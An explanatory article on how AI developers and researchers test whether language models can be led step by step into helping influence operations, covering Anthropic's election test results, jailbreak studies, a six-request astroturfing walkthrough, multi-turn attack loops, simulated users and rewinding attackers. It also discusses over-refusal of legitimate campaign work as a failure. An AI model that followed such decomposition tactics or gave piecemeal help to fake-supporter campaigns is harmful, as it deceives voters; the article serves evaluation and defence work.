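# Testing whether AI models can be led step by step into helping influence operations

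## Influence operations, the two kinds of test, and the gap between their results

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics by deceiving people about who is speaking, what is true or how much support a view has. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as American activists on social media, gathered followers around divisive issues and organised rallies in American cities. US prosecutors described the scheme in detail when they charged the company and thirteen Russians in February 2018.

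Much of what the agency did was astroturfing, which means making a centrally run campaign look like the spontaneous views of many unconnected people. This takes a lot of labour, because someone has to invent the people, give each one a history and a way of writing, produce posts in a language that may not be the writer's own, and track which messages spread. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do much of this work. It can write the same complaint in many different voices, adapt a government's message for readers in another country, sort posts by their writers' politics, or repair the software that runs the accounts.

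Operators already try to use AI models for influence operations. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists such operations among seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic, which develops Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's rules forbid them, and its post of 24 April, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), restates those rules for election years. Nobody may use Claude for deceptive political campaigns, faked content meant to shift political debate, voter fraud, tampering with voting systems or misleading people about how to vote. To enforce the rules, the company uses automated classifiers that flag suspicious use and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. It also trains the model to decline, and developers run tests to see whether such training holds when somebody pushes against it.

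### Single prompts and conversations

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Some red-teamers improvise attacks by hand, and others use software to generate them. Either way, finding one attack that works shows that the model can fail, but not how often. To measure how often, a developer needs a fixed set of cases to run on each new model.

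The simplest suite is a list of single-prompt tests. In each, the developer sends the model a request with no earlier conversation, and a grader (a person or another model) judges the answer against a written rubric. A good list includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that declined everything would get full marks on the harmful requests but be useless to a campaign volunteer who wants help with a leaflet. Declining a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and developers report it as a failure too.

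A multi-turn test grades a model over a conversation of several turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation in which the model can see the earlier turns. In most large suites, a second model rather than a human plays the person seeking help. This second model is called the simulated user, and the model being tested is the target model. The simulated user works from a scenario specification, a written brief that gives it a persona, a goal and tactics. It might start by asking what worries voters in a district, then ask for sample messages, and disclose only near the end that the messages will be posted under the names of invented residents.

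The usual result of such a test is the appropriate response rate, the share of conversations in which every reply from the target model was acceptable. Researchers who study attacks tend instead to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the grader judges that the attacker got the prohibited help.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's April post contains results from both kinds of test. The single-prompt test used 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to have Claude write election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material or civic resources. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them, declining the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a smaller and cheaper line of models, responded appropriately to 99.8%, or all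 but about one.

The company also ran simulated conversations about influence operations, designed to follow the step-by-step tactics of a bad actor. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Opus 4.7, which had no failures on single prompts, therefore failed in about one conversation out of seventeen. The post doesn't give the number of conversations, their length or the rubric, so little more can be concluded from these two figures. The subject of the conversations also differs from that of the 600 prompts, which cover election misuse in general.

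Later documents allow a closer comparison because both of their tests deal with elections. These are system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic introduced a multi-turn suite on election integrity and reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives several models' results on that suite and on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate single prompts.

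Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is the general release, with extra safeguards, and Mythos goes to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tests in two settings. The first is the API, the interface through which software developers reach the model, tested here without any standing instructions. The second is claude.ai, the consumer website, where every conversation begins with a system prompt, a text in which Anthropic tells the model how to behave.

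| Model | Harmful prompts declined or safely redirected: API | Same: claude.ai | Legitimate prompts refused: API | Same: claude.ai | Conversations appropriate throughout: API | Same: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (API) / Fable 5.1 (claude.ai) | 99.67% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.17% | 0.33% | 91% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
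| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.67% | 88% | 93% |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | not offered | 0% | not offered | 93% | not offered |

The single-prompt columns barely distinguish the five models. Four declined every harmful prompt in every setting where Anthropic tested them, and the fifth failed to decline about one in 300 on the API. Such a test can still detect a sudden, large drop in a model's performance, but it can't rank models that all do well on it.

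The models fail in between 7% and 13% of the conversations. Anthropic gives margins of error of four to six percentage points, so it would be rash to rank the models here too. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like their successors, as two forms of one model, yet they scored 88% and 93% on the API. Unless their configurations differed in a way that affects election conversations, the score can vary by about five points with no change in the model.

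The claude.ai system prompt had no visible effect overall on scores in election conversations, which is odd because it helps a great deal on other subjects. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the newest model in the table went from 60% on the API to 94% on claude.ai, and in those about child safety it went from 84% to 100%. In election conversations, the same model went from 90% to 88%. Sonnet 5 also scored a little lower with the system prompt, Fable 5 a little higher, and Opus 5 the same. Anthropic warns against comparing scores across subjects because each subject has its own rubric, but these comparisons are between two settings within one subject.

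One possible reason is the system prompt's content. Anthropic added language on self-harm after its tests found particular weaknesses. The political instructions it describes ask for even-handedness between viewpoints, which an assistant can maintain while helping either party invent supporters. This explanation is a guess, and the margins of error are wide enough that a small benefit could have gone undetected.

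The card also describes a few individual conversations, which give some idea of what the model will and won't help with. Asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 worked on the scene but left out the script of the call, on the ground that it would work just as well outside the novel. In another conversation, the user asked several times, under different pretexts, for a roster of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept declining, but in doing so it described in prose how somebody could put such a roster together, and Anthropic concedes that the description could save a bad actor some effort. The card does not give the grade for that conversation, and a strict grader and a lenient one could disagree about it.

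Two limits apply to all the conversation figures in the table. Anthropic ran the tests without the real-time probes and later monitoring used in production, so a 9% failure rate is not the rate at which people succeed in misusing the finished product. The company also reports no legitimate election conversations to match the harmful ones. In the single-prompt test, legitimate prompts make it possible to detect a model that has become too suspicious. A model that grew wary of every long conversation about campaign work might well improve its conversation score, and the table would not show that it had become too suspicious.

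### Why the percentages do not form a trend

The 94% from April and the 91% that Opus 5 scored in the later suite come from different tests, so the difference doesn't show that Claude has become slightly worse. The April conversations were about influence operations, which need not involve an election, while the suite introduced with Opus 5 is about election integrity. Different scenarios and a different subject are enough to move a score by three points in either direction, regardless of any change in the models.

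In its September card, Anthropic also replaced an earlier test suite on "influence operations and platform manipulation" with a broader one, which has sixteen scenarios and ten conversations generated from each, or 160 in all. The new scenarios include profiling dissidents and creating fictitious citizens for live platforms, and much of what the simulated user requests looks like ordinary work. The grading is also stricter, because partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful even if the model doesn't finish the task. A lower score on the new suite than on the old one would therefore not be evidence that a model is worse.

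The older results have the same problem. Conversation tests on this subject go back at least to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card of September 2025. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a commentary on that card, lists platform manipulation and influence operations among eight risk areas with multi-turn tests, along with romance scams and biological weapons. According to the commentary, the earlier Sonnet 4 failed 20% to 40% of the time in many of the areas, while Sonnet 4.5 failed less than 5% of the time in most. Those failure rates are lower than most in the table above, which come from models a year newer. The scenarios and rubrics changed over that year, so the difference doesn't show that Claude got worse.

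Comparisons within one system card are safer because the company runs the same tests on the old and new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance, but better in those about biological weapons. Its election results were slightly below those of Opus 5, within the margin of error. A newer and more capable model is therefore not necessarily more resistant, even at a company that tests for this before every release. The table reflects a single date and omits Opus 5.5, as well as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

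### Other developers

All of these figures come from one company, which wrote the scenarios, ran them on its own models and had another Claude model play the user. The tables include no models from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, so they don't show whether 91% is good or bad by industry standards. Another company's published score on its own test wouldn't show this either. Ranking developers would require running the same scenarios on every model, with the same simulated user and rubric.

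Outsiders can compare only the results that companies publish. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, Zvi Mowshowitz found the card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's for Mythos and Opus 4.7. A short card leaves outsiders with less to check, but it doesn't prove that the company tested little, since the company may run conversation tests without publishing the results.

Outsiders can run at least the simpler kind of test themselves. After Anthropic reported in October that its newest models had scored 99% for political even-handedness, The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) put 36 pairs of mirror-image political prompts to two Claude models and two from other developers. Such a test measures bias, not whether a model will help deceive voters, and it takes much less work than a suite of adversarial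 conversations. Anthropic has published the dataset behind its even-handedness test so that others can repeat it. The April post mentions no such release for the 600 election prompts or the influence-operations conversations, perhaps because a public collection of attacks would also help attackers.

### What the gap could mean

Opus 5 declined all of the harmful election prompts and behaved appropriately in 91% of the election conversations. The gap may well arise because a patient user can lead the model step by step into giving help it would refuse if asked directly. But the tests differ in more than their format, and each of the other differences could produce a gap even without such leading.

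One difference between the two kinds of test is their content. Anthropic based the single prompts on patterns from real use, while its policy experts wrote the conversation scenarios to put the model under pressure. The model might fail some of those scenarios even if the user put the whole request in one message.

A conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose a model answers any message appropriately 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will get through ten turns without a mistake in about 90% of conversations (0.99¹⁰). That is close to the figures in the table, even though the earlier turns in this example have no influence on the later ones.

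The two kinds of test are also graded differently. For a single prompt, graders judge whether the one answer facilitated the harm the user asked for. For a conversation, they use a rubric written for its subject to judge whether the model behaved appropriately throughout, and they may object to a reply in the middle that would have been acceptable on its own.

The published percentages cannot show how much of the nine-point gap comes from leading the model step by step and how much comes from harder cases, extra chances and stricter marking, because all four change at once between the two tests.

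## Why a harmful campaign can be made of harmless requests

Developers train models to refuse many requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent, because the answer would be dangerous in anyone's hands. A grader can recognise that danger by reading the answer. Influence operations are harder to recognise this way. A resident's post against a plan to build flats on the town car park is ordinary political speech, but the same post is astroturfing if a contractor publishes it under an invented resident's name, along with forty others like it. The difference is who is speaking and how many people seem to agree, and a grader can't see either from the post alone.

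The post need not be false either. The non-profit DISARM Foundation maintains the DISARM framework, a public catalogue of the methods used in influence operations. The foundation's *FAQs* explain that the framework describes behaviour, not content, because information doesn't have to be untrue to be part of a campaign. For example, fifty invented residents could complain about a real rise in parking charges, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in their posts.

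An influence operation uses the same skills as much honest work. Charities and advertisers try to persuade people, councils research what residents want, translators adapt messages for other countries, and novelists write in voices that aren't their own. An operation becomes wrong when someone coordinates such work and hides who is behind it.

### Which tasks a campaign needs

Volunteers began the DISARM framework in 2019. The DISARM Foundation says that the EU's diplomatic service and cybersecurity agency have endorsed its use for sharing information about threats. The foundation's *DISARM Phases* divides an operation into planning, preparation, execution and assessment, and its *DISARM Tactics* lists sixteen tactics, each belonging to one of these phases.

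Planning means setting goals and studying the target audience, including where its members live, which party they support and how well off they are. A candidate's staff do the same before printing leaflets, as does a health department before a vaccination drive.

In the preparation phase, operators develop a narrative, produce content, tailor it to particular groups and choose platforms, as a marketing agency does for its clients. They also set up accounts and organisations and build trust in them, as a real charity does under its own name. DISARM lists creating inauthentic accounts separately, one level below the tactics.

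Execution is also mostly familiar: trying messages on a small audience, publishing them widely, repeating them across platforms and bringing people out to rallies. Two tactics in this phase have no obvious honest counterpart: harming opponents, for instance by harassing them or releasing private information, and staying online by avoiding detection and removal. Afterwards the operators assess what worked, as marketers do. An operator could give a language model most of this work without asking for anything unusual.

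A simulation illustrates how much an influence operation depends on inauthentic accounts. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) describes three campaigns built from DISARM techniques and run on an artificial network of 1,000 accounts, with a language model writing the posts. The campaigns shared only two techniques, choosing a target audience, which any campaigner does, and creating inauthentic accounts.

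In the campaign that introduced a new narrative, the controlled accounts posted and replied much as the others did. Their reach was low and erratic when there were few of them, but they reached over 80% of the other accounts once they made up 30% of the network. Some of this increase came simply from more accounts producing more posts, and an operator is unlikely ever to control 30% of a real platform. Still, the campaign gained reach by adding supposedly separate people, without changing the kind of message. A different campaign amplified a view that was already popular, and it typically reached over 80% even with few controlled accounts. Some of its activity was liking and sharing other accounts' posts, which the operator didn't need to write.

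Invented people can also support one another. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, describes a health campaign with five characters. They include an expert, an anxious patient and a sceptic, who raises fair questions for the others to answer. The sceptic's posts might be the most reasonable in the discussion when read alone, but their purpose is to make a staged debate look real. The report gives too little detail about how the campaign ran for readers to assess its claims of success.

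### A town referendum in six requests

Suppose a town is about to vote on building flats on its car park. Someone paid by a rival developer wants to make it look as though residents oppose the plan. This person makes six requests in one conversation with a model.

| Request | DISARM phase | Who else might ask | What it would measure as a single-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise both sides | Plan | A voter or a local journalist | Accuracy and balance |
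| List the concerns of three groups of residents | Plan | A council preparing a consultation | Skill in audience research |
| Write a post by one resident | Prepare | A resident who finds writing hard | Willingness to help with political argument |
| Rewrite the post in five voices | Prepare | A campaign group preparing sample posts for its members | Range of style |
| Give each voice a name and a life story | Prepare | A playwright, or a teacher planning a mock debate | Willingness to write fiction |
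| Schedule the posts so that the accounts look unconnected | Execute | Hardly anyone with an honest purpose | Willingness to conceal coordination |

The summary and the list of concerns give no hint of deception. The post doesn't either, because the model has no reason to doubt that the resident exists. The request for five voices is slightly odd because one resident needs only one, but campaign groups do circulate several versions of a sample letter for supporters to adapt.

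The request for names and life stories is more revealing. Real supporters already have names, so the user can't be writing for them, which was the most likely honest reason for wanting five voices. The user could still be writing fiction or teaching material, and a careful model might ask what the characters are for. When asking for the schedule, the user first discloses that the posts will appear in public and that readers should not notice their common source. This is astroturfing by definition, and it shows that the five voices were meant to pass as independent people.

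By this point the user has the research, the post, the five versions and the five characters. If the model refuses now, it withholds only a timetable that the user could draw up in a few minutes. If a model recognises the plan only when the user states it, it has already produced most of the campaign's material.

Suppose a developer turns each of the six requests into a single-prompt test. A model that helps with the first five and declines to disguise the accounts gets a perfect score, and deserves it, because refusing to write one resident's post would be over-refusal. But a user who sends the same model the same requests in order may get nearly everything the campaign needs. The developer can therefore learn almost nothing about the campaign from the score, even though it is correct for each request.

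The developer could instead put the entire plan into one message, stating that the residents are invented and that voters must not find out. The model would then have good grounds for refusing, but the test would be too easy, because it could pass by reacting to a few suspicious words. A real operator has no reason to reveal this. Similar openness in Anthropic's 600 election prompts may partly explain why recent Claude models do so well on them.

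Single-prompt tests can therefore err in both directions, because the prompt may be a fragment that gives the model no reason to refuse or a request that openly states its harmful purpose. A developer could instead paste the finished posts and characters into one message and ask only for the posting schedule. This would test whether the model recognises a campaign when it sees all the parts together, but not whether it would have stopped earlier, while producing those parts itself.

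### Studies that test the pieces

DisElect, an early benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing models), came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) sent 2,200 prompts to thirteen models released between 2019 and April 2024. The benchmark consists of two imaginary British operations, one spreading false voting information and the other making claims about fifty members of Parliament. Each has four stages: a news article, a social media user's profile, a post reacting to the news and a reply agreeing with the post. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into refusals, evasive answers, incoherent text and compliance.

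Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts for either operation. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the fifty harmless election prompts included for comparison, so the subject of elections may have triggered their refusals more than deception did. Across all thirteen models, outright refusals were more common for claims about politicians (12.4%) than for false voting information (6.8%). One would expect the reverse if the models were detecting falsehoods, because a model can determine that a library card isn't valid voter ID but usually can't determine whether a particular politician is under investigation. Evasive answers were somewhat more common for voting information, which reduces the contrast, but the oldest and weakest models produced most of those.

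It's hard to say how many of the benchmark's 2,200 prompts the models should have refused. Of these, 200 ask only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town, and another 250 concern a politician's approval of a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the content looks harmless and don't claim that models should refuse all of it. They suggest that detecting misuse may depend on finding patterns across many requests.

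That is sensible, but the evidence is divided between companies. A model's provider can see the requests but may not see the accounts that publish the results, while a social media platform can see only the accounts. If the operator keeps several tasks in one conversation, the model has access to all of them. DisElect doesn't test this. When the model is asked for a supportive reply, it has no record of the resident and news story it has just invented, apart from what the prompt repeats. The researchers also used only one wording for each type of request and didn't try again after a refusal, though an operator probably would.

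A refusal rate also doesn't measure how good the help is. Williams and colleagues tested this separately by asking 2,340 people whether various texts came from a person or a model. On average, people mistook text from nine of the thirteen models for human writing more than half the time. The fragments were therefore often usable, even though many were unobjectionable when read alone.

One study of open-weight models consisted entirely of requests like the one for a single resident's post. Developers publish these models' files, so an operator can run them privately, with no provider watching for misuse. *How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) asked 31 such models to express 90 political opinions, covering nine positions from far left to far right on each of ten topics. Each model wrote a short social media post for every opinion, and did so ten times. Another model scored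 how faithfully each post expressed the opinion, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

The average score was 0.853 before the researchers tried any special technique, and 29 of the 31 models scored higher on the left than on the right. Fifty of the ninety opinions are fairly mainstream, and a sincere supporter might want help with any of them, so a high score is not a failure of safety. Low scores are ambiguous too, because refusals and wildly off-topic posts both count as zero. The lowest-scoring model, a small version of Gemma 3, averaged 0.25, and the score alone can't show whether it was cautious or just bad at the task.

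Ruiz and colleagues then tried several simple jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get round a model's training to refuse. Giving the model examples raised the average to 0.936, but pleading, appeals to authority and attempts to separate the task from its morality all lowered it. Foot-in-the-door, named after the sales trick of getting agreement to something small before asking for more, also lowered the average, by 0.092 overall and by 0.381 for one large Qwen model.

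This doesn't show that models resist gradual pressure, because Ruiz and colleagues built the technique into a prompt instead of conducting a conversation in which the model had already helped with something smaller. Their scoring also measures how well one post expresses one opinion, so it can't show whether the model detected that it was supplying a campaign.

### Studies that ask for falsehoods

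Other researchers ask openly for misleading content. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) started from 9,815 fact-checking articles from the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers used software to group related claims into 501 narratives, such as one that blames COVID-19 vaccines for the deaths of celebrities. For each narrative, OpenAI's GPT-4o mapped the people, places and products involved and their connections, then used the map to write instructions for a misleading tweet. The researchers sent these instructions to four models. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the tweet as probably or clearly breaking the rules on acceptable use.

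The attack success rate was 96.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 89.6% for GPT-4o and 79.2% for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, but 30.6% for the smaller one. When the researchers based each request on a single claim instead of a narrative, GPT-4o's rate fell to 69%. They checked 200 of the judge's decisions by hand. Agreement was almost perfect on the American examples but only moderate on the Indian ones, mainly because one reviewer was much more conservative than the others.

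These rates show that not every model reliably refuses an open request for falsehood. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Part of the difficulty is that a model has to identify the story as false. Refusals were most common for claims about public health, especially COVID-19, where many falsehoods are well known. A local rumour about a politician is harder to identify as false.

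Cuevas and colleagues had the instructions rewritten until the judge rated them as harmful, so the test excludes harmless-looking requests. It also has no matching set of legitimate requests, so the smaller Llama model may have refused more political requests of every kind, not just harmful ones. The study is based on the idea that disinformation works through recurring stories rather than isolated claims, but it tests one tweet at a time.

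Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia compared misinformation with more obviously dangerous content, such as plans for crimes and advice on illegal weapons. With contributions from the company Enkrypt AI, they red-teamed eight models, most of them from 2025. The last model in the table is an open model whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. The figures are the percentages of adversarial prompts that produced a prohibited answer.

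| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI model, safety training removed | 80% | 74.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all the requests for harmful content, but it produced misinformation almost as readily as the model without safety training. Qwen3 showed the same pattern. The misinformation prompts may have been better attacks, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, we would expect this pattern if models learn to refuse things that are dangerous in themselves but have more trouble with text that looks like ordinary news or opinion.

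The report also gives success rates by method of attack. Direct requests worked 12% of the time, requests hidden in a code 31%, conversations that escalated gradually 42%, and single messages that put the request in a misleading context 48%. This suggests that testing a model only with direct requests would make it look considerably safer than it is. The misleading single messages did slightly better than the conversations, so disguising a request may work as well as escalating gradually.

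These results need caution because Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't say how many prompts they used or who or what graded the answers. All eight misinformation scores are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 prompts per model, but that is only an inference. Each method's rate also isn't broken down by model or subject, so the 42% may include conversations about weapons or hate speech as well as misinformation. A reader can't tell whether the six-point difference between conversations and single messages is meaningful without knowing how long the conversations lasted, who played the user and how many attempts each method got.

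## Writing the scenario and simulating the user

According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's policy experts wrote the scenario specifications, and Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one being tested, used them to write the user's messages. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't say who played the user in their conversations.

The election suite in that card has twelve scenarios, including one where the user wants to target voters by their psychological profiles and another where the user wants code that would help clone an elected official's voice. The simulated user escalates in small steps. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, which makes 120 conversations. The card doesn't give their lengths.

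Varying the user's persona and the length of the conversation guards against a result that depends on a single persona or length, but it makes individual failures harder to explain. If the model fails with a hurried campaign manager over twelve turns and passes with a curious student over five, either the persona or the length could be responsible. Separating the two would require changing one while holding the other fixed, and ten runs per scenario leave little room for that.

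The specification largely determines how hard the test is. For the town referendum described earlier, it might describe a freelance publicist (the persona) who wants posts from invented residents (the objective) and starts with ordinary questions about the plan (the tactics). The policy expert must also decide when the publicist reveals that the residents don't exist. If this happens in the second message, the test is close to a single-prompt test preceded by small talk. If it never happens, the target model has little reason to refuse, and it's unclear what a failure would mean.

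Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations in each subject and found that Opus 5 was more willing to help when the user presented a request as a mock-up, fiction or role play. In several subjects, its failures were concentrated in these conversations. The more scenarios with these pretexts a suite includes, the lower Opus 5 would probably score.

### The attack as a loop

Researchers have published many attacks that work over several turns. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", reduce them to one procedure. If the attacker stays in a single conversation, each turn t has four steps:

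1. The attacker reads the conversation so far, Hₜ₋₁, updates its strategy and writes a message, qₜ, meant to advance a harmful goal, G.
2. The target model reads Hₜ₋₁ and qₜ and writes a reply, rₜ.
3. The message and reply are added to the conversation, so that Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + (qₜ, rₜ).
4. A judge (the grader) compares the output with G and gives it a score, sₜ.

The attack succeeds if the score sₜ reaches the threshold τ at any turn t ≤ N, and fails otherwise. The tester sets τ beforehand, and N is the turn budget, the largest number of turns the attacker may use.

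The attacker and the judge are given G from the start, but the target model has to infer it from the conversation, as in the referendum example.

The highest score decides the result, so the number of turns N and the threshold τ matter a great deal. Suppose a judge scores the target's replies to the six referendum requests 0, 0, 1, 2, 6 and 9. With a threshold of 5, the attack succeeds at the fifth turn. With a threshold of 8, it succeeds only at the sixth. A tester who stops after four turns would record a failed attack and call the model safe, although the model behaves the same way in every case.

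Anthropic's election test has a similar structure, because one inappropriate reply fails the conversation. The test uses a rubric in place of τ. The card gives neither a turn budget nor a numerical threshold, so an outsider would have to guess both to repeat the test.

In the survey's full procedure, an attacker can also hold several conversations at once and use what it learns in one to steer another. It can divide the goal among unconnected sessions and put the pieces together afterwards. No single session then contains the whole plan, so even a careful model may have nothing to detect. The election suite, as Anthropic describes it, consists of single conversations, so it tests neither tactic.

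### Scripts, simulated users and people

The loop can use different kinds of attacker. Li and colleagues mention human operators, fixed templates and models, among others. The choice affects what the test costs, whether anyone can repeat it and how hard it pushes the target.

| Attacker | How it chooses the next message | Cost | Repeatability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Someone wrote it beforehand | Very low | Every target gets the same messages | Low, because it can't react to replies |
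| Simulated user | A model writes it after reading the last reply | Low to moderate | The brief stays the same, but the messages vary | Depends on the model, the brief and the number of tries |
| Human tester | A person decides | High | Poor, because people differ in skill | Potentially high, because people can invent new approaches |

A fixed script is easy to rerun, and differences between two models' scores can't come from different user messages. But a script can't adapt to the target's replies. Suppose the target refuses to rewrite the resident's post in five voices, and the next scripted message asks for names for those five voices. That request no longer makes sense, so the target may pass the remaining turns without facing a real attempt to lead it into helping. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *SimulatorArena*, that pre-written user messages lead to unnatural,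 shallow conversations.

A simulated user can respond to a refusal with a new pretext, as a real operator might. But this means each target gets a somewhat different test. A model that refuses at the third turn may face a series of new pretexts, while one that helps at once gives the user no reason to try any. The results also depend on the model playing the user. If a developer replaced Opus 4.6 with a more persuasive model, scores could fall without any change in the targets.

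Human testers provided early evidence that conversations can expose weaknesses that single messages miss. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced red-teamers up to half an hour per attempt. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they report that the red-teamers succeeded 20 to 65 percentage points more often than six automated single-turn attacks combined. They warn against a one-to-one comparison because the people had several turns and the software had only one.

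The gap between human and automated attackers looks much smaller in the outside tests of Opus 5's cyber safeguards two years later. According to Anthropic, testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on a set of example tasks and completed one, with prompting that the company doesn't expect to work widely. Testers at 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Automated attackers run by 10a Labs and Gray Swan also completed none, though Gray Swan's had 150 attempts per task. People did slightly better than software, but one success is weak evidence of a difference. The model, the defences and the tasks were all different from those of 2024, so we can't tell from these results how much of the change came from better defences.

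### How persistence changes the result

An attacker can also improve its chances by trying again. Anthropic's card shows this in its tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model will read during a task, such as a web page or a file. The company warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It therefore also uses an adaptive attacker, built by Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts at each of forty coding scenarios.

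With extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering) and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios. Opus 4.8 was about thirteen times as vulnerable as Opus 5 by share of successful attempts, but less than twice as vulnerable by number of scenarios.

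Both comparisons are correct, but they describe different attackers. The share of attempts applies to an attacker who tries once, and the share of scenarios applies to one who can try 200 times and needs a single success. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The risk of detection applies to influence operators too, since a provider may notice an account that keeps asking for fake supporters.

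The card doesn't report how many of the twelve election scenarios had at least one failed conversation out of ten. That number would be more useful than the published 91% for judging the risk from an operator who is willing to start again.

### A much stronger attacker in the same card

Anthropic gives the attacker far more help in its test of cyber safeguards than in its election test. In the cyber test, the attacker is a helpful-only model, meaning a version with less training to refuse. It is instructed to act like a human red-teamer and get the target model's help with tasks such as locking a victim's files for ransom or copying data out of a network. Each task runs in an isolated computer environment.

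| | Election test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6 with a written specification | A helpful-only model acting as a red-teamer |
| Opportunities | Ten conversations per scenario | Up to 400 calls to the target |
| After a refusal | No special feedback or rewinding described | Told when a safeguard blocks it, and can rewind |
| Test of success | A rubric for the conversation | An automatic check that the task was completed |
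| Target | The model without production safeguards | The model with its safeguards |

Rewinding gives an attacker a considerable advantage. When a refused request stays in the conversation, the target can take it into account if the user tries a more innocent version. An attacker that rewinds can remove the refused request but keep what it learned from it, so the target sees a user who has never asked for anything suspicious. A person using a chatbot can do much the same by opening a new conversation, so the election test omits a tactic that even an unskilled operator could try.

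Despite these advantages, Anthropic reports a very low success rate for the cyber attacker, while the milder simulated user in the election test got an inappropriate reply in about one conversation in eleven. This gap doesn't show that Opus 5 is worse at resisting election misuse than cyber misuse, because the cyber attacker has to get past classifiers as well as the model and complete a working attack. The election test has no classifiers, and it counts a single bad reply as a failure even if the user couldn't run a campaign with it.

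Anthropic could give its election attacker more attempts, a helpful-only model and the ability to rewind. An automatic check would be much harder to add, because a program can verify that a file is encrypted but can't tell whether a set of posts is astroturfing. Even in a separate test where a model runs a whole campaign on simulated social media, with accounts and audience figures that software could track, the company scores the result with a rubric.

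Anthropic also uses a stronger simulated user in its automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model tests the target in about 1,600 scenarios, some of them attempts at misuse. The investigators include a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, and they can rewind and restart conversations. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested in this audit, but it scored about the same as the others in the election conversations. The two results don't conflict, because the audit covers many kinds of misuse and uses a different scale, but they show that a model's rank can depend on the simulated user.

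### Whether simulated users behave like people

Most real operators may be weak attackers, so a simulated user who attacks weakly can still be realistic. To judge realism, researchers need to compare simulated users with people who have the same goals.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) started from about 1,000 real conversations in which someone spent at least four turns on one task with a chatbot. They summarised each task and had seven simulated users pursue it with a GPT-4o-mini assistant. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, or 21 per message. GPT-5.2, playing a character suited to the task, wrote 2,102 words per conversation, or about 300 per message. Six of the seven simulated users wrote more than real people, while UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote less.

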